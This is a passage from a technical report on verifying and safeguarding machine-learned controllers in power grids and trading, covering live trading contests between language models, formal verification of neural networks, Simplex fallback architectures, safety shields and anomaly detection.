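The parties settled in May 2020 (Collyer Bristow, *How has AI impacted litigation?*, 2025), so no court ruled on these questions. A Singapore court had already decided a simpler case, *B2C2 v Quoine*, about a trading program that was "largely deterministic". The judge looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the relevant part of the program. That test is hard to apply to a trained policy, even one that always gives the same output for the same prices, because its developers never considered most of the trades it would make.

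### Changed parameters at Two Sigma

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled charges against the investment firm Two Sigma. The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which affected the firm's investment decisions. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

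The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) reports that prosecutors later charged the employee, Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. They allege that when Two Sigma found out about his changes, he changed more parameters to hide them. Two Sigma fired him in 2024.

This kind of change is hard to see in a code review, whether or not a firm's models use machine learning, because the code stays the same while the numbers it reads change. Such numbers determine nearly all of a trained network's behaviour, and a reviewer can't tell by looking at a million of them that somebody has altered a few. A firm can detect the change without understanding the network by calculating a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, when it approves the model. It can then refuse to trade if the file in use gives a different hash. It can also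 require a second person to approve every new version, though neither measure establishes that the approved version is any good.

### Language models as traders, 2025–26

A language model can trade if a program puts market data into its prompt and converts its reply into an order. This behaviour is also learned, although the developers trained the model on text and not on trading profits. Backtests are particularly unreliable for language models because the training text may describe what happened after each simulated trade. For example, a model trained in 2025 and backtested on data from early 2020 may have been trained on accounts of the pandemic. Researchers have therefore tested such agents on live markets.

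Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research firm Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade six crypto assets on one exchange. It started on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. According to Ross's *Zero alpha*, a program sent each model its current holdings and the state of the market every three minutes, and prompted it to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. Asianet Newsable reports that the models received only numbers and no news.

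ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances. Qwen3 Max ended with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799 left, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. Together the six lost about 30% of their money. Because these were real accounts, the cost of trading had already come out of the balances. (Jiemian puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, while ForkLog's balance implies 59%.)

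HKU Business School in Hong Kong ran a longer test in which ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies, the S&P index and precious metals for six weeks from April 2026. Its *Testing AI in the Real World* reports returns from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, and finds that models that traded more did not necessarily earn more. The announcement does not give trading costs or specify whether the money was real, and it names Qwen as the most profitable model in one place and Kimi in another.

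Luck could explain most of this spread. If ten worthless strategies each had a volatility of 20% a year, their returns over six weeks would have a standard deviation of about 7%, and on average the best would gain 10% and the worst would lose 10%. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena and last in Hong Kong, although with a newer version of the model. Qwen did well in both, which is weak evidence of skill. Over 17 days, a strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of nearly 8 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, even if it were the only one tested. According to Asianet Newsable, Nof1 itself cautioned that the early results might be luck.

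It is also hard to say exactly what is being tested. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, an account of Alpha Arena, reports that small changes to the prompt affected the models' behaviour. A firm that approves an agent therefore has to approve the prompt along with the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which describes a daily live trading test that had run for two months, criticises earlier tests for using a fixed agent structure, because they compare models and not complete agents. Both the Hong Kong researchers and *LiveTradeBench* (2025), another live test, found that scores on ordinary tests of knowledge or reasoning did not reliably predict trading results.

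### Limits outside the policy

A firm that can't establish whether a policy is good can still limit what the policy does. In the standard example of why such limits matter, which involved ordinary software rather than machine learning, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. A setting that switched on the new code on the seven servers switched on an abandoned function on the eighth. That function no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, it made about four million trades, which left Knight owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others.

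The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic check against the limit would have stopped the orders within about a second, whatever had caused them.

The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires such checks. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks wrong. The broker must control these checks itself, even when a client's program generates the orders. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

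Firms usually combine several limits. An order limit might reject any order above $1 million or priced more than 5% away from the last trade. A position limit caps the total holding in one asset. If a fund buys shares with its own money and holds at most 5% of its value in each company, the failure of one company costs it at most 5%. The loss on a short position has no limit, because the fund has to buy the shares back at the market price. If that price triples, a short position worth 5% of the fund costs the fund 10% of its value.

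A loss limit stops trading once a fund has lost a stated amount, but the fund can still lose more than that. Suppose a fund has 60% of its money in one share and stops trading after a 5% loss. If the share opens 20% lower after bad news overnight, the fund has lost 12% before the limit can take effect.

None of these limits would catch a policy that loses money slowly through trades of normal size, so they would probably have missed the changes at Two Sigma. Limits on one firm also do not address the risk of many trading systems selling at the same time.

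People also need authority to stop the system before they know what is wrong. At Knight, staff tried to fix the fault while the servers were still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and the old function then started on those servers too. At VWM, the client had asked for trading without human intervention, and it still took a written demand to stop it after the account had lost $22 million. A firm can name someone who may stop trading without asking a manager or the client.

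Some of these limits closely resemble limits on a grid controller.

| On a grid | In a portfolio | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum charging rate or generator output | Maximum order size | Software can check both before acting |
| Battery capacity | Position limit | The battery enforces its own limit, but software has to enforce the fund's |
| Waiting time before acting on the same line again | Maximum number of orders per second | Both slow down a faulty controller |
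| Relay that disconnects equipment | Switch that cancels open orders and blocks new ones | The fund keeps its positions, which can go on losing money |
| Voltage and line limits, checked with the power-flow equations | No counterpart | No equation gives the price after an order |
| N-1 rule | Stress test on imagined market falls | A grid has a list of elements that can fail, but people have to invent the market falls |
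| No counterpart | Amount the firm is prepared to lose | A grid operator can't set aside a budget for blackouts |

A fund can usually stop trading for an hour with little harm, but a grid has to balance supply and demand all the time, so its controller needs a replacement as soon as it stops. Deep hedging is closer to the grid. If a bank switches off the policy, it is still liable for the option it sold, and the shares it holds soon stop matching the option's risk. The bank then needs a fallback controller, and the delta rule is an obvious candidate because people can read it and calculate it by hand.

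## Proving limits on a trained network, from 2019

Order and position limits act on a trained policy from outside. Since 2019, power engineers have also proved limits on what a trained network can output, before anyone uses it. For the street battery, an engineer might try to prove that the network never discharges the battery while every voltage on the street is above 1.03. Nobody can test all 10²⁰ combinations of readings, but a trained network is a fixed formula, so a proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once.

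### Networks that imitate optimal power flow

Much of this work concerns networks that imitate optimal power flow. Researchers solve the problem for tens of thousands of demand patterns, then train a network to predict the solutions from demand alone, much as Chubu's engineers did with voltage settings. A conventional solver refines its answer over many rounds of calculation, while the network needs a single pass of additions and multiplications. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the voltage at every node. These ran 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the solver. Networks that predicted only the generators' settings were only 40 to 140 times as fast, because a second program still had to calculate the rest of the grid's state.

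The predictions are usually close to the solver's answer, but the cheapest settings often lie exactly on a limit. In the earlier example of a city with two 140 MW lines, the optimal power flow solution is to import 280 MW. If the neural network's prediction is 1% too high, the city imports 282.8 MW and overloads each line by 1.4 MW. Ordinary training penalises that error no more than a safe underestimate of the same size.

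Errors can also add up at a single generator. In many of these studies one generator, the slack generator, makes up any difference between total demand and the output of the others. If 18 other generators each produce 5 MW too little, the slack generator has to produce an extra 90 MW, which may be more than it can supply.

### Searching for the worst input

A proof starts from a stated input region, such as every load between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and a stated limit, such as 140 MW on a line. The engineer then writes the network as a set of equations and inequalities. Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore always in one of two linear cases. If its input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, its output z satisfies

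z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ hb and z ≤ a − l(1 − b),

where b is either 0 or 1. Setting b = 1 forces z to equal a, and setting b = 0 forces z to be zero. An optimisation program then searches the region for the input that breaks the limit by the most. If the largest possible excess is zero, the limit holds throughout the region. Otherwise the program returns an input that breaks it, which the engineer can examine.

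A network with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Take

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

for x between 0 and 1, and suppose y must not exceed 0.8. The simplest method tracks only the range of each quantity. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each unit outputs at most 0.5 and y is at most 1. This does not prove the limit. Splitting the problem into cases does. If x is 0.5 or less, the first unit outputs zero and y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. If x is 0.5 or more, the second unit outputs zero and y = x − 0.5, which is also at most 0.5. The simple ranges failed because they allowed both units to reach 0.5 together, and x would have to be 0 and 1 at the same time for that to happen.

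The number of combinations of cases makes the proof difficult. Two units have four combinations, and 150 units have about 10⁴⁵. Solvers can rule out most combinations many at a time, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

Newer programs therefore start with straight-line bounds. For an input a between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(a) never exceeds 0.5(a + 0.5). For the two units above, the upper bounds are 0.5x and 0.5(1 − x), which add up to 0.5 for every x. This proves the limit without splitting the problem into cases, because the lines, unlike the ranges, depend on x. The bounds are still loose in places, such as at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0 and the bound is 0.5. Such gaps can build up over many layers.

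*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that combines such bounds with case-splitting. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the program divides the region and calculates tighter bounds for each part. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once. The program can still run out of time, in which case it returns "unknown", meaning that it has not proved the network either safe or unsafe.

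*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) applies the same verifier to systems that act repeatedly, in order to find a set of states that the system can never leave once it is inside. If a formula gives the next state from the current one, it is enough to prove that every state in the set leads to a state in the set. The street battery's written rule makes this easy to check. At noon, with a one-second delay, the next voltage is 1.06 − 0.5(v − 1.03). Every v between 1.03 and 1.06 gives a next voltage between 1.045 and 1.06, so a voltage that starts in the first range stays there as long as conditions do not change. If a trained network replaced the rule, the verifier would have to do this calculation.

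### From 9 nodes to 793

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed was the first framework of this kind for power systems. Their networks labelled operating points as safe or unsafe, and a safe point had to survive the loss of a line. For a 9-node grid, the four inputs were the outputs of two generators and a wind farm, plus one uncertain load. The researchers calculated how far all four could rise from their minimum before the network's label could change from safe to unsafe. For one network, this was 32.7% of each input's range.

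The grid itself was safe only up to 31.7%. The proof correctly showed that the network labelled every point in that region as safe, but some of those labels were wrong. To prove that a network is right, an engineer needs a separate statement of the right answer. Line and voltage limits have the advantage of providing one.

The search also found misclassified points that were useful for training. On a 14-node grid, changing each input by 0.5% made a network wrongly classify a safe point as unsafe. When the researchers added 1,152 such examples to the training data for the 9-node grid, accuracy on new test points rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

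Size was already a problem. For a 400-unit network on a 162-node grid, the solver found no answer within 50 minutes. After the researchers retrained the network with 80% of its weights set to zero, the solver took 22 seconds.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, turned to networks that imitate optimal power flow. They used the DC version of the problem, a linear approximation that treats every voltage as constant. For each grid, they trained five networks on demand patterns with each load between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They then compared the worst violation in all 100,000 training and test samples with the proven worst case. The table gives averages over the five networks.

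| Nodes | Mean error, as a share of generator range | Worst line overload in the samples | Proven worst line overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.01% | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 | 0.31% | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 162 | 0.61% | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW |
| 300 | 0.90% | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

On the 118-node grid, the proven worst case was almost 33 times the worst overload in the samples. The solver ran until no uncertainty remained, so these worst cases are exact, and an input that causes each overload exists. Random sampling misses such inputs because they lie at the edge of the region. If a bad overload requires 20 particular loads to be in the top tenth of their ranges, independent random sampling would find that pattern about once in 10²⁰ samples.

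An event that rare may never happen on a real grid, so the proven figure does not mean the network is likely to overload a line by 510 MW. But real loads do not vary independently. A heatwave can push 20 loads to the top of their ranges on the same afternoon, and a test with independent random loads would be unlikely to include such a case.

The proofs took a laptop 4.8 minutes per network on average. Venzke and colleagues also found that training a network on a wider range of demand than it would be used for partly remedied large violations. On three of the grids, cutting 8% of maximum load from both ends of the range allowed in use reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, instead reduced the worst cases by including the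 physical equations in training.

Giraud and colleagues worked on the full AC problem, in which voltages vary and the equations are no longer linear. During training, they calculated straight-line bounds on the worst violation and added them to the penalty that training reduces. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the trained networks. Because the program checks one threshold at a time, they ran it repeatedly, lowering the threshold after each success and raising it after each failure. In the two-unit example, the program would confirm a threshold of 0.5 and reject 0.25, since x = 0 gives 0.5. If time ran out, they kept the lowest threshold the program had confirmed. The results are therefore upper bounds on the worst violation, which may actually be lower.

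The table shows their results for the networks that predict every voltage. Violations are fractions of nominal voltage beyond the permitted range.

| Nodes | Time limit for the search | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, training with the penalty | Worst violation in 5,000 tests, training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 s | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 100 s | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
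| 300 | 300 s | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 300 s | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The improvement is large, and on the 793-node grid it required only about 40% more training time. On the 57-node grid, the ceiling for line overloads fell to zero, which proves that the predicted voltages never overload a line. But a ceiling of 0.35 for voltage violations is far too high for running a grid. If the upper limit were 1.05, as on the street, the proof would still allow a voltage of 1.40. Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this kind on large grids. This means that they obtained a ceiling for every type of violation, not that the networks always respect the limits.

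Part of the gap between the ceilings and the test results comes from loose bounds. The ceilings for these networks stayed large even when the researchers shrank the range of demand almost to a single point. Running a network at a single point gives its true output, so a large ceiling there mostly reflects the method. More computing time might lower the ceilings, but the researchers also attribute the looseness to the non-linear power equations, which are hard to bound tightly.

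For networks that predicted only generator settings, the ceilings on generator voltage were much lower, at 0.10 or less. But the verifier can't analyse the second program, which calculates the rest of the grid, so these proofs leave out the lines and all the other voltages. With the penalty, the worst line overload in tests on the 300-node grid rose from 1.20 to 1.77 units, or about 120 to 177 MW on the usual base for these test grids.

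Proving a low ceiling on the predicted voltages would not be enough to establish that the real ones were safe. The predicted voltages determine how much power each node draws, and this may not match the demand that the network received as input. On the 793-node grid, the match for active power at individual loads averaged 84.9% with the penalty and 89.5% without it. If an operator applied the generator settings, customers would use what they actually demanded, and the real voltages would differ from those in the proof.

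### Stability from the form of the controller

Engineers can avoid the search by designing the network so that its output can't break the limit. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks that end in a repair or completion layer, which turns any output into a feasible one. Suppose two plants can produce up to 200 MW and 150 MW and must together supply 300 MW. If the network outputs 210 and 95 MW, a repair step can cut the first to 200 and raise the second to 100. The result meets both limits and the demand however badly the network was trained, though it may cost more than the best answer. Violations of line and voltage limits are harder to repair because each line flow or voltage depends on many settings at once.

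In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020), Wenqi Cui, Yan Jiang and Baosen Zhang used the same idea to guarantee stability. They trained controllers for the inverters of batteries and solar panels, which can respond to a change in frequency almost at once. Each controller measures the frequency at its own location and serves the same purpose as a generator's droop setting, but its response does not have to be linear.

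The proof is easiest to follow with one generator and one inverter. Let ω be the deviation of the frequency from its nominal value, and u(ω) the amount by which the inverter reduces its output in response. The generator obeys

M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω),

where M measures the inertia of its spinning mass, D its natural damping and p the surplus of power before anything responds. The frequency stops changing at the value ω* for which p = Dω* + u(ω*).

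A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at the settled state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. If one exists, the system has to approach the settled state, much as a ball in a bowl with friction has to end up at the bottom. Here V = ½M(ω − ω*)² will do. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)).

The first term is negative unless the frequency has settled. The second can't be positive if u never decreases as ω rises, because its two brackets then always have the same sign. V therefore keeps falling for any such u. If u sloped downwards at ω* too steeply for D to compensate, a small deviation would grow.

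For a whole grid, Cui and colleagues added the energy associated with the differences in phase angle between nodes. The line terms cancel because the power that leaves one end of a line arrives at the other. Each controller must still respond more strongly to a larger deviation and not at all at the nominal frequency.

They built this condition into the network. For frequencies above nominal, the controller is a sum of ReLU units,

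u(ω) = s₁ReLU(ω − b₁) + s₂ReLU(ω − b₂) + …,

with b₁ = 0 and each later b larger than the one before. The slope of the response after each threshold is the sum of the s values so far, so training only has to keep these sums from becoming negative. With s values of 3, −2 and 4, the slopes are 3, 1 and 5. A mirrored set of units handles frequencies below nominal. A linear droop rule is the special case with one unit on each side. In simulations of a 39-node New England test grid, the trained controllers performed better than the best linear droop rule.

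The guarantee assumes a simplified grid in which lines lose no power, voltages stay constant and inverters respond without delay. The proof also covers only states close enough to the settled one, with the phase angles at the two ends of each line less than 90° apart. Delay matters because a frequency controller with a steep response and slow measurements could meet the condition of Cui and colleagues and still oscillate, like the street battery's rule.

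Stability also means only that the frequency will settle, and it may first fall far enough to trigger load shedding. Because the simple controller reads only its local frequency, it can't use a weather forecast or a measurement from the other end of the grid. Using such information was part of the attraction of a learned controller for the street battery.

### The assumptions behind a guarantee

All these proofs are about models, and as Li and colleagues point out, they apply to a real system only if their assumptions hold there. For a network that imitates optimal power flow, the main assumptions concern the grid's layout, the range of demand and the network's weights.

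Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed grid layout, so their proof no longer applies when a line goes out of service and the flows change. Their 118-node grid has 186 lines. At 4.8 minutes per proof, covering the loss of any one line would take about 15 hours, and covering the loss of any two would take about 57 days, plus the time to train a network for each layout.

They also left out loads above 100% of the stated maximum, because the problem then often had no solution without disconnecting customers. This is a sensible choice for training, but it means that the guarantee does not cover demand even 1% above the maximum, where an emergency begins.

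The proof also holds only while the weights stay fixed. In Jiangsu, the software replaced the agent twice a week, and each replacement would have needed a new proof. At a few minutes per check this may be practical, unless the verifier runs out of time on the new network. In the design of Cui and colleagues, by contrast, a retrained controller keeps the guarantee as long as its new weights meet the same conditions.

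Faulty measurements affect some guarantees more than others. If a proof shows that a generator setting always stays between 50 and 200 MW, it holds for any readings in the region, including wrong ones. A guarantee about line flows also requires accurate readings, because the flows depend on the actual loads. If a meter shows 80 MW where customers are using 100 MW, the calculated flows are wrong even though the network and the proof are sound.

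Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers and labelled each assumption by what it concerned. Assumptions about models made up 53.8% of the labels, and those about sensing and perception only 8.5%. Yet safety, which often depends on what the sensors can detect, was the most common kind among the 321 guarantees. When researchers stated an assumption about a neural network, it was usually a property from training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change. Many safety guarantees also held only if the system started from a stated set of conditions.

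These percentages describe papers on control, verification and runtime assurance rather than working systems. Li and colleagues sorted the statements by hand, which involves judgement, and they acknowledge that page limits may explain some omissions. An unstated assumption may still be true, but an engineer who wants to use the guarantee has to work out what it is before checking it.

As an example of a well-stated assumption, they cite Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay's safety guarantee for systems that sometimes lose measurements. The guarantee assumes that at most a fixed number of readings are missing in any run of a given length, for instance two in every ten. An operator can count the missing readings to find out whether the guarantee still applies.

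## Checking each action while the system runs, 2001 to 2026

A proof covers one version of a trained network under stated assumptions. Engineers can instead check each action just before it takes effect, as a broker's software checks orders against a position limit. They then have to trust the check and whatever acts in the network's place when an action is rejected, but both can be much simpler than the network.

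### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, called Simplex, in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. An advanced controller that nobody has verified runs the system most of the time. A fallback controller, simple enough to verify, is ready to take over, and a monitor switches between the two. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, says the design combines the safety of the simple controller with the features of the advanced one.

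Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software while a plant kept running, and did not at first involve machine learning. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* and demonstrated it on equipment that deposits thin films from a plasma.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper by Sha, explains the principle with two sorting programs, one slow but verified and the other fast but unverified. A third program, small and verified, lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any item, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The final output is therefore correct however bad the fast program is.

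A monitor can rarely check a control command in this way, because it has no quick test for the right charging rate. Instead it predicts the state the command would lead to. If the fallback controller could still stabilise the system from there, the monitor lets the command through, whether or not it is a good one. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

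The trusted parts still need verification. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt them, that they run on time, and that they work correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for. For example, a trained network that shares a computer with its fallback could use up the processor time the fallback needs.

Simplex is attractive for trained networks because its safety argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works. If a frequently retrained agent like the one in Jiangsu ran with a verified monitor and fallback, nobody would have to prove each new version safe. A German research project that ran from 2021 to 2025 planned such a safety layer for power systems. According to DFG's *Safe-Guarding Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems*, the layer would verify each proposed action, run a fail-safe controller if the action was unsafe, and be the only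 part that needed certification. The description gives the project's aims but no results.

### When the fallback has to take over

If the monitor switches to the fallback only after the system breaks a limit, it may be too late. A car travelling at speed s and braking at a rate a needs a distance of s²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 25 metres. If the car is 24 metres from a wall, no controller can prevent the crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

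*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, in which the system meets every limit now, from recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can keep the system within those limits. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the system is still in a recoverable state.

For the street battery, whether a state is recoverable depends on how full the battery is. Suppose the sun would push the voltage to 1.06 for another three hours, and the trained network is holding it at 1.04 by charging at 80 kW. The fallback, the written rule, would hold it at 1.05 by charging at 40 kW, which needs 120 kWh of free capacity to last three hours. If only 40 kWh is free, the battery fills within an hour of the switch and the voltage returns to 1.06, which could not be predicted from the 1.04 reading alone.

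The monitor also needs a margin for the time between its checks. A common method is to multiply that time by the fastest rate at which the state can change. If the network can charge at up to 80 kW and the monitor checks every 15 minutes, the network can fill 20 kWh of the free capacity before the next check. The monitor should therefore switch when free capacity falls to 140 kWh. This figure depends on the battery, the street and how long the sun might last, so it would be wrong for another street. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each use.

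For larger systems, it may be impossible to calculate all the recoverable states in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative in which software repeatedly simulates the fallback from the current state and checks that it reaches a condition already known to be safe. If the surroundings change, engineers only have to update the simulation. However, the simulation's predictions become less reliable the further ahead it runs.

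American F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn and his aircraft dived. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers required it to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions, in that order of priority. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on these tests, the designers decided that the system should act only within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

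Switching back and forth between the two controllers near the boundary wears out equipment such as tap changers faster. The monitor can prevent this by leaving the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, as the F-16 system does until the aircraft is clear of the ground. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead blends the two controllers' outputs to avoid a sudden change. But a blend of a safe action and an unsafe one may be unsafe. If the fallback would charge the battery at 40 kW and the network would discharge it at 32 kW, an equal blend charges it at only 4 kW.

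### Correcting single actions

A safety filter can also leave the learned controller in place and change only the actions that would break a limit. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed one such method, shielding, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). People write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always or never happen, and a program combines the rule with a simplified model of the environment to build the shield.

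To do this, it starts with the forbidden states and adds every state in which every available action could lead to a forbidden state. It then treats the added states as forbidden too and repeats the step until there are none left to add. Every remaining state has at least one action that keeps the system among the remaining states, whatever the environment does. The shield can either give the agent a list of such actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. It can also operate during training, so the agent doesn't have to break a limit to learn about it. The calculation depends on the simplified model, and a large grid has far too many states to go through one by one.

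Control barrier functions do a similar job for quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage. An engineer defines a function h(x) that is positive while the system is inside its safe region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For a system that acts in steps, the filter allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, each step can use at most half of the remaining margin, so the system may approach the limit but never cross it. If the proposed action breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets it.

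Suppose the street's voltage v is 1.04 and the limit is 1.05, so h = 1.05 − v = 0.01. One unit of action means discharging the battery at 4 kW, which engineers believe raises the voltage by 0.001. The network proposes 8 units. The filter allows a rise of at most 0.005, so it cuts the action to 5 units, and the expected voltage is 1.045. The original 8 units would also have kept the voltage within the limit, at 1.048, but with less room for the next step.

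Now suppose the utility has connected the street through a longer cable during repairs, and each unit actually raises the voltage by 0.0025. The five approved units raise it by 0.0125, to 1.0525, which exceeds the limit. The software calculated correctly but used too low an estimate of each unit's effect. At γ = 0.5, the limit holds only if the true effect is no more than twice the estimate.

Outside changes can also affect the voltage. Even if the estimate is right, the sun could come out from behind a cloud before the next check and raise the voltage by 0.006, to 1.051.

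An engineer can allow for such errors by stating how large they might be. If the effect could be between 0.001 and 0.0025 per unit, the filter should calculate with 0.0025 and allow only 2 units. The voltage would then end between 1.042 and 1.045. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general form of this remedy, which is to include a range of possible behaviour in the model. The guarantee then depends on that range being wide enough.

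### A shielded agent in Grid2Op, April 2026

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op, the French grid operator's simulator. A high-level policy, trained by reinforcement learning on a 14-node grid, chose between doing nothing and disconnecting one line. The shield simulated each choice one step ahead and blocked it if any line would exceed its limit.

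The paper gives two versions of the shield. In the main text, the limit is usually 100% of a line's capacity, and the shield searches for the safe action that differs least from the proposed one. In the appendix, the limit is 98%, and the shield replaces a blocked action with doing nothing.

The table gives averages. A line loading of 1 means the line is at its limit. Episodes ended after 200 steps, or just under 17 hours at five minutes a step.

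| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes, normal conditions | Learned, no shield | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not given |
| | Learned, with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| | Random actions, with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
| 14 nodes, one line forced out | Learned, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Learned, with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
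| | Two-level, with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Learned, no shield | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level, no shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-level, with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield helped most when a line was out, roughly tripling the time that the ordinary learned policy lasted. But a shield could not run the grid by itself. Under normal conditions, random actions with a shield lasted less time than the learned policy without one.

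Malik calls safety an invariant that the shield enforces, but when a line was out of service, the average peak loading under the shielded policy was 1.14, well over the limit. One likely explanation is that losing the line had already overloaded others. Vetoing further actions does not relieve an existing overload, and disconnecting another line could make it worse.

The two-level controller did best in this test, but its shield intervened only about once every four episodes, so the policy's own choices probably account for most of the improvement. Malik does not report how the two-level policy performed without its shield when a line was out, so the effects of the policy and the shield can't be separated. On the larger grid, all four controllers lasted the full 200 steps, and the ordinary learned policy kept the peak loading at 0.88 without a shield. That result doesn't fit Malik's conclusion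 that such policies are insufficient for grid control.

The tests were also small. Surviving all 20 episodes gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. As in the French competitions, the simulation that checked each action used the same physics as the test. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable model, and that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that build up more slowly. The preprint is unfinished and still contains a drafting note to replace two figures.

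### Anomaly detection and the protective shell

A filter checks the limits its designers wrote down, while anomaly detection can also react to conditions nobody listed, by comparing the system's behaviour with a model of normal operation. Furrer (2026), in *Cyber–Physical Systems: The Last Defense*, proposes surrounding a system with a "protective shell" that monitors it, analyses anything unusual, plans a response and carries it out. Some checks are programmed, such as a permitted range for a signal, and others use trained models. The shell can block or change a command, correct a sensor reading, or switch the system to a restricted mode, for example by limiting a car to 80 km/h after its antiskid control fails.

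One technique in Furrer's examples is CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which detects small deviations that persist. At each reading it calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k),

where dₜ is the deviation from the expected value and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. Suppose a voltage sensor starts to read 0.002 too high, k is 0.001, and the alarm sounds when S reaches 0.005. Each reading adds 0.001, so the alarm sounds on the fifth, although none of the readings looks alarming by itself.

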